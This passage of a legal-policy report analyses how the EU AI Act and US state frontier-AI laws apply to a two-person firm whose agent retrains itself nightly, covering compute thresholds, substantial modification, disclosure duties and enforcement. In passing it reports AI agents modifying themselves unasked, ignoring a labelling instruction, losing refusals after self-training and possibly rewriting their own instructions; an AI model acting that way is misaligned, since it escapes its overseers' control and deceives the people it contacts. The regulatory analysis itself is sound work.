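These fallbacks apply only when the original compute can't be estimated, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists them directly under the one-third rule as though they always applied. The firm can estimate the original compute because the maker published both the parameter and token counts, so its threshold is a third of 6.9 × 10^24, or 2.3 × 10^24. If the maker had kept the token count secret and the firm had no other way to estimate it, the threshold would be 69 times lower for the same model and training. The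 modifier would face a stricter threshold only because the maker withheld information, which is hard to justify as a measure of how much the model has changed.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. Law-firm notes give conflicting dates, but the document itself is dated 18 July 2025. There appears to be no 2026 revision. The Commission's download page listed only the July 2025 text in April 2026, and its FAQ still gave the one-third rule, adding that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

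Two later developments may explain some of the confusion. The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026, mainly to deal with problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The Commission's AI Office has also issued a separate FAQ. As CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes the FAQ, duties may depend on how much a model is modified and who has operational control of the result.

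### The firm's nights against the threshold

The table shows how long the firm would have to train before reaching each threshold, if the compute from all its nightly training is added together. The last column assumes 100 times as much training per night, or one billion tokens. The bottom row gives the fixed threshold from what was apparently the Commission's consultation draft, as described in *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

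| Line | FLOP | 10 million tokens a night | 1 billion tokens a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the original model's compute | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 million nights (3,300 years) | 12,000 nights (33 years) |
| Fallback, original with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 million nights (4,800 years) | 17,400 nights (47 years) |
| Fallback, any other original | 3.3 × 10^22 | 17,400 nights (47 years) | 174 nights |
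| Fixed line in the draft | 3.3 × 10^21 | 1,740 nights (5 years) | 17 nights |

Under the rule that applies to the firm, the founders will never become providers through nightly training. Even with a hundred times as much compute each night, they would take 33 years to reach the threshold. That increase would require about 108 GPU-hours a night, or 14 GPUs running for eight hours.

A firm training on a billion tokens a night would, however, pass the lower fallback in less than six months. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, a third of the original compute costs about $3.9 million, whereas the lower fallback costs about $56,000. A small company with some investment could spend $56,000 on a single training run.

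Real methods for nightly learning may use more compute than the firm's. The heaviest version of the sleep-time training that Liu and colleagues tested took 21 GPU-hours per day of experience. Even if all those hours counted at the speed the Commission assumes, a developer using this method on the firm's model would need about 170 years to reach the one-third threshold, or two and a half years to reach the lower fallback threshold.

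All of this concerns changes to the model's weights. The firm could also let its agent rewrite its own prompt, reorganise its memory and replace its scaffold's code every night without adding any training compute. Yet stored strategies alone made Shao and colleagues' coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Whether successive updates add up

The table counts compute cumulatively across nights, but the Commission does not say whether a series of modifications should be treated this way. It refers only to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular. If each night is a separate modification, the firm uses less than a millionth of the original compute each time and can continue indefinitely without reaching the one-third threshold.

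Adding up the compute from the firm's nightly training runs seems the better reading of the rule. Otherwise anyone could avoid it by splitting one large training run into many small ones. The Commission also treats everything the original provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of a single lifecycle, and expects a provider near the 10^25 FLOP threshold to track its compute throughout. This is only an analogy, because the Commission notes that different considerations apply when another actor modifies the model. But each night's adapter builds on the previous one, so it would be artificial to treat each as a new modification.

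The choice of reading makes no practical difference for the firm as described. It matters for a developer who trains on a billion tokens a night and has to use the lower fallback threshold. That developer would become a provider after 174 nights on one reading and never on the other.

Even if the compute from successive updates is counted together, two problems remain. The first arises if the firm finds a fault and returns to the adapter from three weeks ago. The model it now runs contains nothing from those three weeks, so it would be odd to count their compute, but the guidelines don't settle this for fine-tuning. The second arises if the founders publish their altered weights and others modify them further. If ten developers in turn each add a tenth of the original model's training compute, the final model has had twice the original's compute. But the Commission's test applies to each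 modifier separately, and each is well below one-third, so none of them becomes a provider.

### Whether generated text counts

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts often takes more computation than the training itself. Whether that computation counts as training compute depends on which of the Commission's two definitions applies.

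For ordinary general-purpose models, training compute means compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". The natural reading excludes compute used to generate text, which only supplies material for an update. The word "directly" seems to support this reading even in reinforcement learning, although one could argue that an update there is impossible without the model's generated attempts.

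A broader definition applies to models with systemic risk and to deciding whether a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP. It includes the compute used to generate training text that isn't publicly accessible, even if the text is discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The definition excludes compute that went into a separate reward model, which scores the attempts.

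Suppose the firm had its agent write 100 million tokens of practice work each night and trained on the best 10 million. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so generating the practice work would take 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP, more than three times as much as the training. Under the broader definition, the firm would use 8.3 × 10^18 FLOP a night and reach a third of the original's compute in about 760 years instead of 3,300. But its agent learns from customer work it would have done anyway. The Act counts activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and answering a customer's email is unlikely to qualify.

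### Whether compute is a good measure

The case for compute thresholds rests largely on convenience. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute correlates with capabilities and risks, is quantifiable, is known early in a model's development, and can be verified by outsiders. A company has to reserve GPUs before a large training run, so it knows roughly where the model will fall relative to a threshold before the model exists. Tests for dangerous capabilities can't be run until later. Heim and Koessler present thresholds as a first filter for bringing models to a regulator's attention, followed by closer examination to determine what oversight each model needs.

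A compute threshold also spares small developers almost automatically. A student who fine-tunes a model on a laptop can tell, without a lawyer or benchmark tests, that the compute used is far below the one-third threshold. The Commission had this in mind when it chose a measure that is simple to check, and it says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller actors could use fairly easily.

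The main objection is that training compute is becoming a worse measure of capability. A model can solve harder problems with the same weights by reasoning for longer, and none of that extra computation is training. Reinforcement learning on reasoning can greatly improve a model with a fraction of the compute used in its original training. Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, takes even less compute by the Commission's count, which excludes the compute that went into the stronger model. Fine-tuning the firm's model on a billion tokens of a stronger model's worked solutions would take 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, 12,000 times less than the one-third threshold.

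*Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, an issue paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the Act's thresholds may lock in particular technologies and business models and may not reliably capture the true level of risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* similarly criticises the one-third rule because it may miss modifications that use little compute but substantially change a model's behaviour.

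Some evidence already supports that criticism. A short run of self-training made Shao and colleagues' models less safe. The edit that made Fan and colleagues' model better at maths used almost no compute, although the model first ran tests on itself for hours.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews of the thresholds to keep up with the pace of change in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Reviews would help with the 10^25 line, which becomes outdated as the average model grows, but would do less for the one-third rule. If the Commission cut the fraction from a third to a hundredth, the firm would still take about 99 years to reach the threshold. Catching the firm within a year would require a fraction of about one ten-thousandth, which would also catch a great many people who fine-tune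 a model once on harmless data.

Compute therefore works reasonably well for finding the few models whose makers spent enormous sums on training. It is a poor test of whether a modified model has changed in a way that matters, because it measures the effort behind the change and not its effect. The Commission partly acknowledges this, since its underlying test is a significant change in the model and compute is only the indicator. The Commission can still find that a modification that used little compute has made someone a provider, although a small developer reading its FAQ would have little reason to expect this.

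### Measuring the change in behaviour

The obvious alternative is to test the modified model and compare it with the original. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe how one might do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre. They explicitly include a model that runs on a user's laptop and fine-tunes itself on that user's habits, which is close to the firm's private variant. They argue that how a change came about should not affect whether the result counts as a new model.

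Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile, a set of scores for its level of ability in four broad cognitive domains. If the original has scores *C*ₒ,ᵢ and the altered model has scores *C*ₐ,ᵢ, the distance between them is

*d* = Σ |*C*ₒ,ᵢ − *C*ₐ,ᵢ|

that is, the sum of the differences in each domain, ignoring whether the score rose or fell. They chose this distance partly because of how it handles a series of updates. Take two domains with invented scores of 3.0 and 2.0. One update moves them to 3.2 and 1.9, a distance of 0.3, and the next moves them to 3.5 and 1.7, a further 0.5. The distance from the original to the final model is 0.8, exactly the sum of the steps.

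Adding up the steps works only while each score keeps moving in the same direction. If a third update returned the first score to 3.0, the steps would add up to 1.3, but the model would be only 0.3 away from the original. Measuring the distance from the original has an advantage for the firm over counting compute, because nobody has to decide whether 365 nightly updates count as one modification or 365. A tester can compare the current model directly with the one the firm downloaded. The downloaded model must be the baseline, because if the firm only compared each day's model with the previous day's, a slow drift would never cross a threshold.

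Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe a finer method, which compares how two models answer each question in a multiple-choice test. The score, CAPA, runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means both models always make the same choice with complete confidence and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models would. The method can detect narrow changes that leave broad abilities intact, but the result depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses.

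The preferred method has a serious gap for self-modifying agents. Much of the damage researchers have found so far is a change in what a model is inclined to do, such as obeying a harmful instruction it used to refuse. A model can lose its refusals while its abilities stay the same, so the capability distance would be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest also profiling the model's propensities, but leave that for future work. They also set no threshold for either method, because they regard it as a policy choice.

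Another problem is that full testing every morning could easily take longer than the night's training, and a two-person firm would need someone to maintain the tests. The study therefore also considers proxies that are easier to measure, including compute and the amount of training data, and proposes experiments to test how well they predict changes in behaviour. The one-third rule is such a proxy, but the Commission bases it on an expectation and offers no measurements of how well it predicts those changes.

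Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can establish in advance how far nightly training can change a model, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Such a limit might let a developer avoid repeated testing.

### Models that never stop learning

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that continual learning, in which a model updates itself from what it encounters in use, undermines any rule based on what the model was like at release. Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as users' copies develop in different directions, and there may eventually be at least as many models as users. Audits before release have the same weakness, because a laboratory or company could gradually add a dangerous ability to a model, or weaken a safeguard, without meaning to.

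Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, wrote the essay as a warning about a possible development, since no large laboratory had released a general-purpose model that learned from everyday use the way a person does. The essay's examples are more modest, such as the coding company Cursor, which updated one of its models several times a day. Small developers can already build a crude version of a model that learns from use by training an adapter each night.

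There is good evidence for the argument's claim that further training can change a model's inclinations, including its willingness to refuse. Its claim that nightly training on a small budget adds dangerous abilities is less clear. A year of the firm's training uses a tiny amount of compute compared with the original run and consists mostly of routine office work. On present evidence, the original model's training compute may still be a fair guide to the agent's abilities, though it may indicate little about how the agent will behave.

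Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to create pressure for continuous monitoring, scrutiny of individual copies, or limits on how model makers allow their models to change. All of these are easier when a company hosts every copy on its own servers. The firm's model is on the founders' machine, so an outside monitor would need access to that machine and to the customer emails the agent learns from. The maker of the downloaded weights can no longer limit how they change.

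## What the EU AI Act requires of small developers

The two-person firm will almost certainly never become a model provider under the one-third rule. But the AI Act also regulates AI systems, which are working applications such as the firm's agent, and those rules have no compute threshold. The firm can have legal duties as soon as it has a customer, even before it trains anything.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The two institutions reached a political deal in May 2026, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. It postpones the strictest duties and reduces paperwork for smaller companies, but leaves the Act's main provisions on learning systems and on model providers as they were. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the definitions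 of AI system, provider and substantial modification unchanged.

For the firm's three variants, the Act works out roughly as follows.

| | Private hobby use | Paid service | Publication of the altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the founders supply | a system, to themselves | a system, to customers | a model, or part of one |
| Their role | exempt as deployers, possibly still a provider | provider of the system | no role, while below the one-third threshold |
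| Duties in December 2026 | at most, disclosure to outsiders | disclosure, marking of generated text, AI literacy | none |
| Duties from December 2027 if the agent screens job applicants | unlikely to arise | the full high-risk rules | none; they fall on whoever builds the screening system |

### Roles and exemptions

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, infers from its input how to produce outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition covers both a system that never changes and one that retrains itself every night, and adaptiveness does not by itself create any duties.

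The 2024 Act did not use the word "agent". According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the Commission considered adding agentic concepts through the 2026 amendments but decided against it. However, a new annex that sorts testing bodies by specialism has one category for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI" and another for systems that learn from their environment. These categories determine which bodies may test such systems, but do not add to developers' obligations.

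A provider is whoever develops a system and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a company that modifies another provider's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of a new system. The example sets no minimum amount of training, unlike the one-third rule for models. The definition covers the paid service even without this example, since the founders assembled the agent themselves.

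A business that uses the agent is a deployer, but a customer who uses it to plan a holiday is not. Moving the firm outside the EU would make little difference, because the Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable.

The personal-use exemption removes only the obligations of deployers. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so on a literal reading the founders are providers of the agent they run at home, and no personal exemption covers that role. This probably requires little of them beyond ensuring that, if the agent emails a plumber, the plumber learns that an AI wrote the message. A court might also find that they are not providers, because a nameless home-made agent is not put into service under anyone's "own name or trademark". The exemption ends when the use becomes professional, which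 for the European Commission includes any activity that regularly brings an economic benefit. A founder who lets the home agent send invoices for freelance work is therefore no longer exempt.

The Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is research, as well as testing and development before a system reaches the market. An experiment like Irregular's would qualify. The paid service would not, even if its founders regard each night's training as development, because the agent is already in service. Inviting ten companies to try an early version on real email would not be exempt either, because the exemption for early development excludes tests in real-world conditions. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act provides a regulated route for such tests of high-risk systems but seemingly none for other systems. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and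 Microsoft gave support or input to the series this paper belongs to.

The founders who publish an adapter supply a component, because the adapter does nothing until someone loads it with the original model and a scaffold. The transparency duties do not apply to free and open-source components that are not AI systems. The founders are also far below the one-third threshold, so publishing the adapter creates no duties for them under the Act, even if it removes the model's refusals or has memorised a customer's accounts. Data protection law still applies to the accounts.

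A small developer who publishes a whole agent, including its scaffold, supplies an AI system. The Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. An agent that writes to people is subject to transparency duties, so the exemption is of little use to its developer. A hobbyist who uploads such an agent outside any commercial activity can make the stronger argument that they have not placed anything on the market.

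### Prohibited and high-risk uses

Most of the Act's prohibited practices have little to do with routine office work. But two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026 could matter to a developer whose agent can make images. They cover sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A provider may not supply a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

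The European Parliament and Council list refusal training as one possible safeguard. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a provider who relies on the original model's refusals may start with an adequate safeguard that becomes inadequate within months. The firm's language model cannot produce images, but its agent could call an image generator.

A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. The developer's size does not matter. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documentation. In one of CERRE's examples, a company builds a tool on a general-purpose system to rank job applicants by their CVs, and that purpose alone makes the company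 the provider of a high-risk system.

A general office assistant is harder to classify. CERRE describes staff who rank applicants themselves but ask an assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates, and finds it unclear whether this is enough to make the assistant high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a provider who presents a system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, as intending those uses too, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. An exclusion that appears only in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. On that view, founders who advertise an agent for "all your office work" may be selling a high-risk system without knowing it. Splitting the work between several agents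 would not help, because the draft also covers linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

Self-modification makes an agent's purpose harder to determine. Suppose one customer keeps asking the firm's agent to shortlist applicants. The agent stores a strategy for this, and the next adapters make it better at the task, but nobody has changed the purpose in the firm's documents. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to systems whose real purpose emerges from their behaviour, and asks for guidance on who is responsible in such cases.

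A customer who deliberately turns the agent into a screening tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Act, the firm must then give the customer technical documentation, warnings about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn the agent into a high-risk system. Stating this exclusion clearly and consistently is therefore probably the most valuable compliance step for a two-person firm, and it costs almost nothing.

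### The high-risk rules and the relief for small firms

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust. Before launch, the provider shows in a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. A firm that provides a hiring tool does this assessment itself. Among systems for the listed purposes, only biometric ones may need an assessment by an outside body.

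These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether nightly training counts as such a change. A developer could argue that the design is the training loop, which stays the same while the weights change. That argument would be much weaker for an agent that rewrites its own scaffold.

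The Act lets small firms use a simplified form for technical documentation, which testing bodies must accept, and scale their quality management system to their size. The 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized firms simplify parts of that system, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises. A two-person firm could already do so as a microenterprise. Member States must also have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for developing and testing AI, in operation by August 2027. These measures lower the cost of compliance, but a small firm must still reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification.

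One amended provision is poorly suited to small developers. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except when the tool is a general-purpose AI model. Read literally, the provision requires a two-person firm with a hiring tool to have a written agreement with the company whose weights it downloaded, even though that company may never have heard of the firm. Authorities can now fine either side for breaking this rule.

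### Provisions for systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also mitigate any loops that remain. The firm's nightly training is such a loop by design. If the agent shortlists too few women on Monday and the scaffold selects that work as training data, the agent may shortlist even fewer on Tuesday.

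This duty does not apply to ordinary systems. A new Article 4a allows their providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. The article mentions the case where outputs influence later inputs, but it expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

The Act treats a high-risk system as new after a substantial modification and requires another conformity assessment. A substantial modification is a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. A customer or other third party who makes such a change becomes the provider. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules lets a manufacturer reassessing a product skip tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

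Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

Neither rule helps with the firm's ordinary office agent. Whether a modification is substantial is judged by comparing the system with the version that was first assessed, and CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no such version. After a year of nightly training, the agent could behave quite differently, and no provision would require the firm to check it again unless its purpose had become high-risk.

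### Whether a self-modifying agent's changes can be planned

Suppose that in 2028 the founders launch a version of the agent that shortlists job applicants. A CERRE paper discusses a similar case, in which a company regularly retrains a hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. The paper leaves open whether this is a substantial modification.

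In the first assessment, the founders could write that the scaffold trains an adapter each night on 10 million tokens of the agent's own work. This is accurate, but it doesn't indicate how the agent will behave after this training. Article 43(4) refers to predetermined changes to the system "and its performance", so describing the procedure alone is probably not enough.

A better plan would set limits on the agent's results, such as a minimum accuracy, a maximum difference in shortlisting rates between groups, and a minimum rate of refusing harmful requests. The founders would also add an update gate that tests every new adapter and keeps the old one if the new one fails. They would then have planned the range in which the agent may change, though not the individual changes. Accepting such a plan seems the most sensible reading of the exception, and it fits CERRE's view that changes must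 stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

Because there is no known way to limit the effect of nightly training in advance, the founders depend entirely on testing after each night. A small test may be too imprecise for this. If the agent answers 90% of 110 test questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 110), or 2.9 percentage points, so a real fall of three points could easily go unnoticed. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is 0.7 points. The gate must also compare each new version with the one from the first assessment, so that it includes slow drift over many nights.

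A gate also catches only the problems it tests for, so a test of coding skill alone would probably have missed the loss of refusals in Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

Changes to the scaffold are harder to plan than changes to the weights. CERRE proposes that regulators list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, including fine-tuning, new tools, revised system prompts and weaker safeguards. Such a list suits self-modifying agents much better than counting compute, because it covers changes that involve no training. But if an agent may write any tool it finds useful, its developer cannot describe its functions in advance. To do so, the developer would have to restrict the agent to approved tools, which removes part of the reason for building it.

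Nobody can plan a change that an agent makes without being asked, as the agent in Irregular's experiment did. The founders can only try to prevent such changes, for example by denying the agent write access to its own weights. If the agent still modifies itself in a hiring tool they host, they remain the provider and probably need a new assessment. If the agent runs on a customer's machine, responsibility is much less clear, because the Act's rule on third parties assumes that a person or company made the modification.

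A plan for changing one AI system can also miss the effects on others. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk and others use that rating to advise on anaesthetic or set alarm thresholds. The provider of the first system improves it under a plan declared in advance. None of the systems has undergone a substantial modification, yet the others now receive ratings they were never tested on. A firm whose agents share one adapter could have the same problem.

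The founders also have an incentive to write a loose plan. CERRE observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and a broad definition means fewer reassessments later. Because the provider of a hiring tool carries out its own assessment, outsiders might not see an overly broad plan until something went wrong. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The exception's value will depend largely on how specific a plan those guidelines require.

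### What agents must disclose

The transparency duties in Article 50 matter most to the paid service today. They apply from 2 August 2026, whether or not the system is high-risk. A provider must design a system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI.

The European Commission applies the Act's disclosure requirement to agents that book appointments, handle correspondence or make purchases. Such an agent should disclose that it is artificial and say whom it acts for. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether the agent will interact with a person, the agent should make these disclosures whenever it is reasonably likely to do so. It should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports results.

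The firm's customers know that they bought an AI agent, but the people who receive its emails may not know that they are dealing with one. A label at the top of each email would satisfy the duty to tell them, but a notice in the firm's terms and conditions would not. The exception for obvious cases covers situations with "almost no doubt left", such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers.

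People must receive this information throughout the system's life, which is hard to ensure when the agent can change itself. If the founders only add an instruction to the prompt, the agent may ignore it, as the Mac Mini agent ignored its labelling instruction. It may also rewrite the instruction or train itself out of following it. The Commission wants uncertain cases handled "at the architecture level". For the firm, that should mean adding the label to every outgoing email with code the agent has no permission to edit.

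Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that for agents this requirement covers content that people will see but not intermediate processing steps. A provider would therefore mark an agent's emails but not its notes to itself.

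The guidelines are not binding, and they arguably go further than the Act on agents. Article 50 requires that people know they are interacting with an AI, but it does not mention the person behind the AI. Conventus Law, commenting on the May draft, said it moved from requiring disclosure when interaction is certain to requiring it when interaction is plausible. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

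The remaining duty is AI literacy. Since the amendments, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Two founders who built the agent themselves should easily meet this requirement.

### What a modifier owes as a model provider

Under Article 53, a modifier who passes the one-third threshold must document the model for the authorities, inform developers who build systems on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification, so the modifier has to add to the original maker's documentation but not reconstruct it. If the modifier releases the model under a free and open-source licence, only the copyright and summary duties apply. A firm that trained on customers' emails would have to include that source in the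 public summary.

The duties are much heavier for a model with systemic risk, and they apply even if the model has an open licence. Meeting them takes a specialised team, because the provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The two thresholds are close together for the firm's model. Its maker used 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train it, so anyone who modifies it becomes a provider after adding 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The systemic-risk presumption depends on the cumulative compute used to train a model. If that includes the original training, adding a total of 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP would bring the model to the second threshold, 10^25. A well-funded company that passed the first threshold could reach the second by using about a third more compute on its modifications.

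### Who would enforce the rules

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). It can now demand information from a model provider, evaluate the model, order corrective measures and impose fines. These powers do not apply to the two-person firm unless it is a model provider.

National market surveillance authorities would normally supervise the firm's agent, because the firm uses another company's model. The AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same company, or one in the same group, developed both, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. If the firm passed the one-third threshold and became the provider of its own modified model, supervision of the agent might move to the AI Office.

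National authorities received their enforcement powers on the same day, but many were not ready to use them. The European Parliament and Council cite the late establishment of these authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, has published an explanation of the disclosure duty that covers agents, but checking whether thousands of small services follow the duty takes far more staff than explaining it.

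An authority can investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint from anyone affected. An investigation of the firm would more likely start with a complaint, perhaps from someone who discovers that a long email exchange was with a machine. By the time an official examines the agent, it may have retrained itself many times. The 2026 amendments expressly allow the AI Office to order the companies it supervises to preserve data and documents, but they give national authorities no matching power. Those authorities would have to rely on their general powers to demand evidence, and a firm that overwrites its adapter each night may have little left to hand over.

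For breaches of the transparency duties, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €200,000 would therefore pay at most €6,000. Article 101, which covers fines on model providers, has no such rule for small companies. Its maximum is the higher of the two figures, although any fine must be proportionate.

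### Whether the light duties leave a gap

The Commission intended most people who modify models to have few obligations, which is reasonable because most fine-tuning is harmless and most people who do it could not afford a compliance department. The Act ties its heaviest duties to particular uses, whatever the developer's size. A two-person firm that screens job applicants will have to meet the same requirements as a large company, but with simpler forms. CERRE warns that a low threshold for treating a change of purpose as high-risk would turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into providers, contrary to the Act's proportionate approach. Other laws, including data protection law and the Product Liability Directive, also continue to apply.

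The argument that the Act leaves a gap is that the known harms can occur during ordinary office work, where an agent can stop refusing harmful requests, memorise a customer's accounts or learn to obey strangers. The maker of the original model tested a version that is no longer running. The firm never becomes a model provider. As the provider of an ordinary system, it must label the agent's messages, but the Act doesn't require it to test an update, keep the previous version or tell customers that the agent has changed. People who receive a correctly labelled email can learn from the label that an AI wrote it, but not whether that AI still has the safeguards it had last month.

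The argument for light duties is convincing for private hobbyists and for developers who fine-tune a model once, but it is weaker for a paid service that changes every night. Legislators recognised that learning systems need special rules, but they wrote the main ones only for high-risk uses. The Commission considered adding rules on agents when it later drafted its amendments and decided against it, so the omission is at least partly deliberate. But deciding not to burden small firms does not establish that their agents are safe, and neither the Act nor its amendments contain such a finding for general-purpose agents that retrain themselves.

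## Laws in the United States and China

The EU's AI Act gives the two-person firm some duties as soon as it has a customer. Three American states also have AI safety laws, but these apply only to people who train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The laws' heaviest duties fall on companies with large revenues. China's main rules on generative AI apply to those who offer a service to the public, whether or not they train frontier models and whatever their revenue.

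### Three state laws on one pattern

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York Governor Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity", then signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

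The table draws on the text of the California act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also gives the split starting date for Illinois.

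| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Frontier model | more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute | same | same |
| Large frontier developer | frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates | same | same |
| Duties of every frontier developer | transparency report at release; serious incidents reported within 15 days | same, but within 72 hours | same, but within 72 hours |
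| Further duties of large ones | published safety framework; summaries of catastrophic risk, including from internal use | same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty, for large ones only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | same as New York |

The firm's base model is far below the threshold in all three laws, and its founders are not frontier developers under any reading of them. Even if the computation from their nightly training were added to that of the original run, they would need about 130,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. A model with 32 billion parameters would reach the threshold during its original developer's training only if that developer used about 520 trillion tokens, so most models that a small developer can afford to retrain will probably stay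 below it.

The harder case is a small firm that starts from a model already above the threshold. Suppose the founders switch to an open-weight model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active on every token. Its maker trained it on 100 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The founders keep their nightly loop of 10 million tokens, which now takes 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

### Whether fine-tuning makes someone a frontier developer

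California's act counts a model's compute cumulatively, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* interprets the act the same way. The founders' altered model is therefore a frontier model from the first night.

On a plain reading, the founders are not frontier developers. A frontier developer must have trained, or started to train, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used ..." at least the threshold amount of compute. The founders have used a ten-millionth of the compute that the model's maker used, and at their current rate they would take about 23,000 years to reach the threshold.

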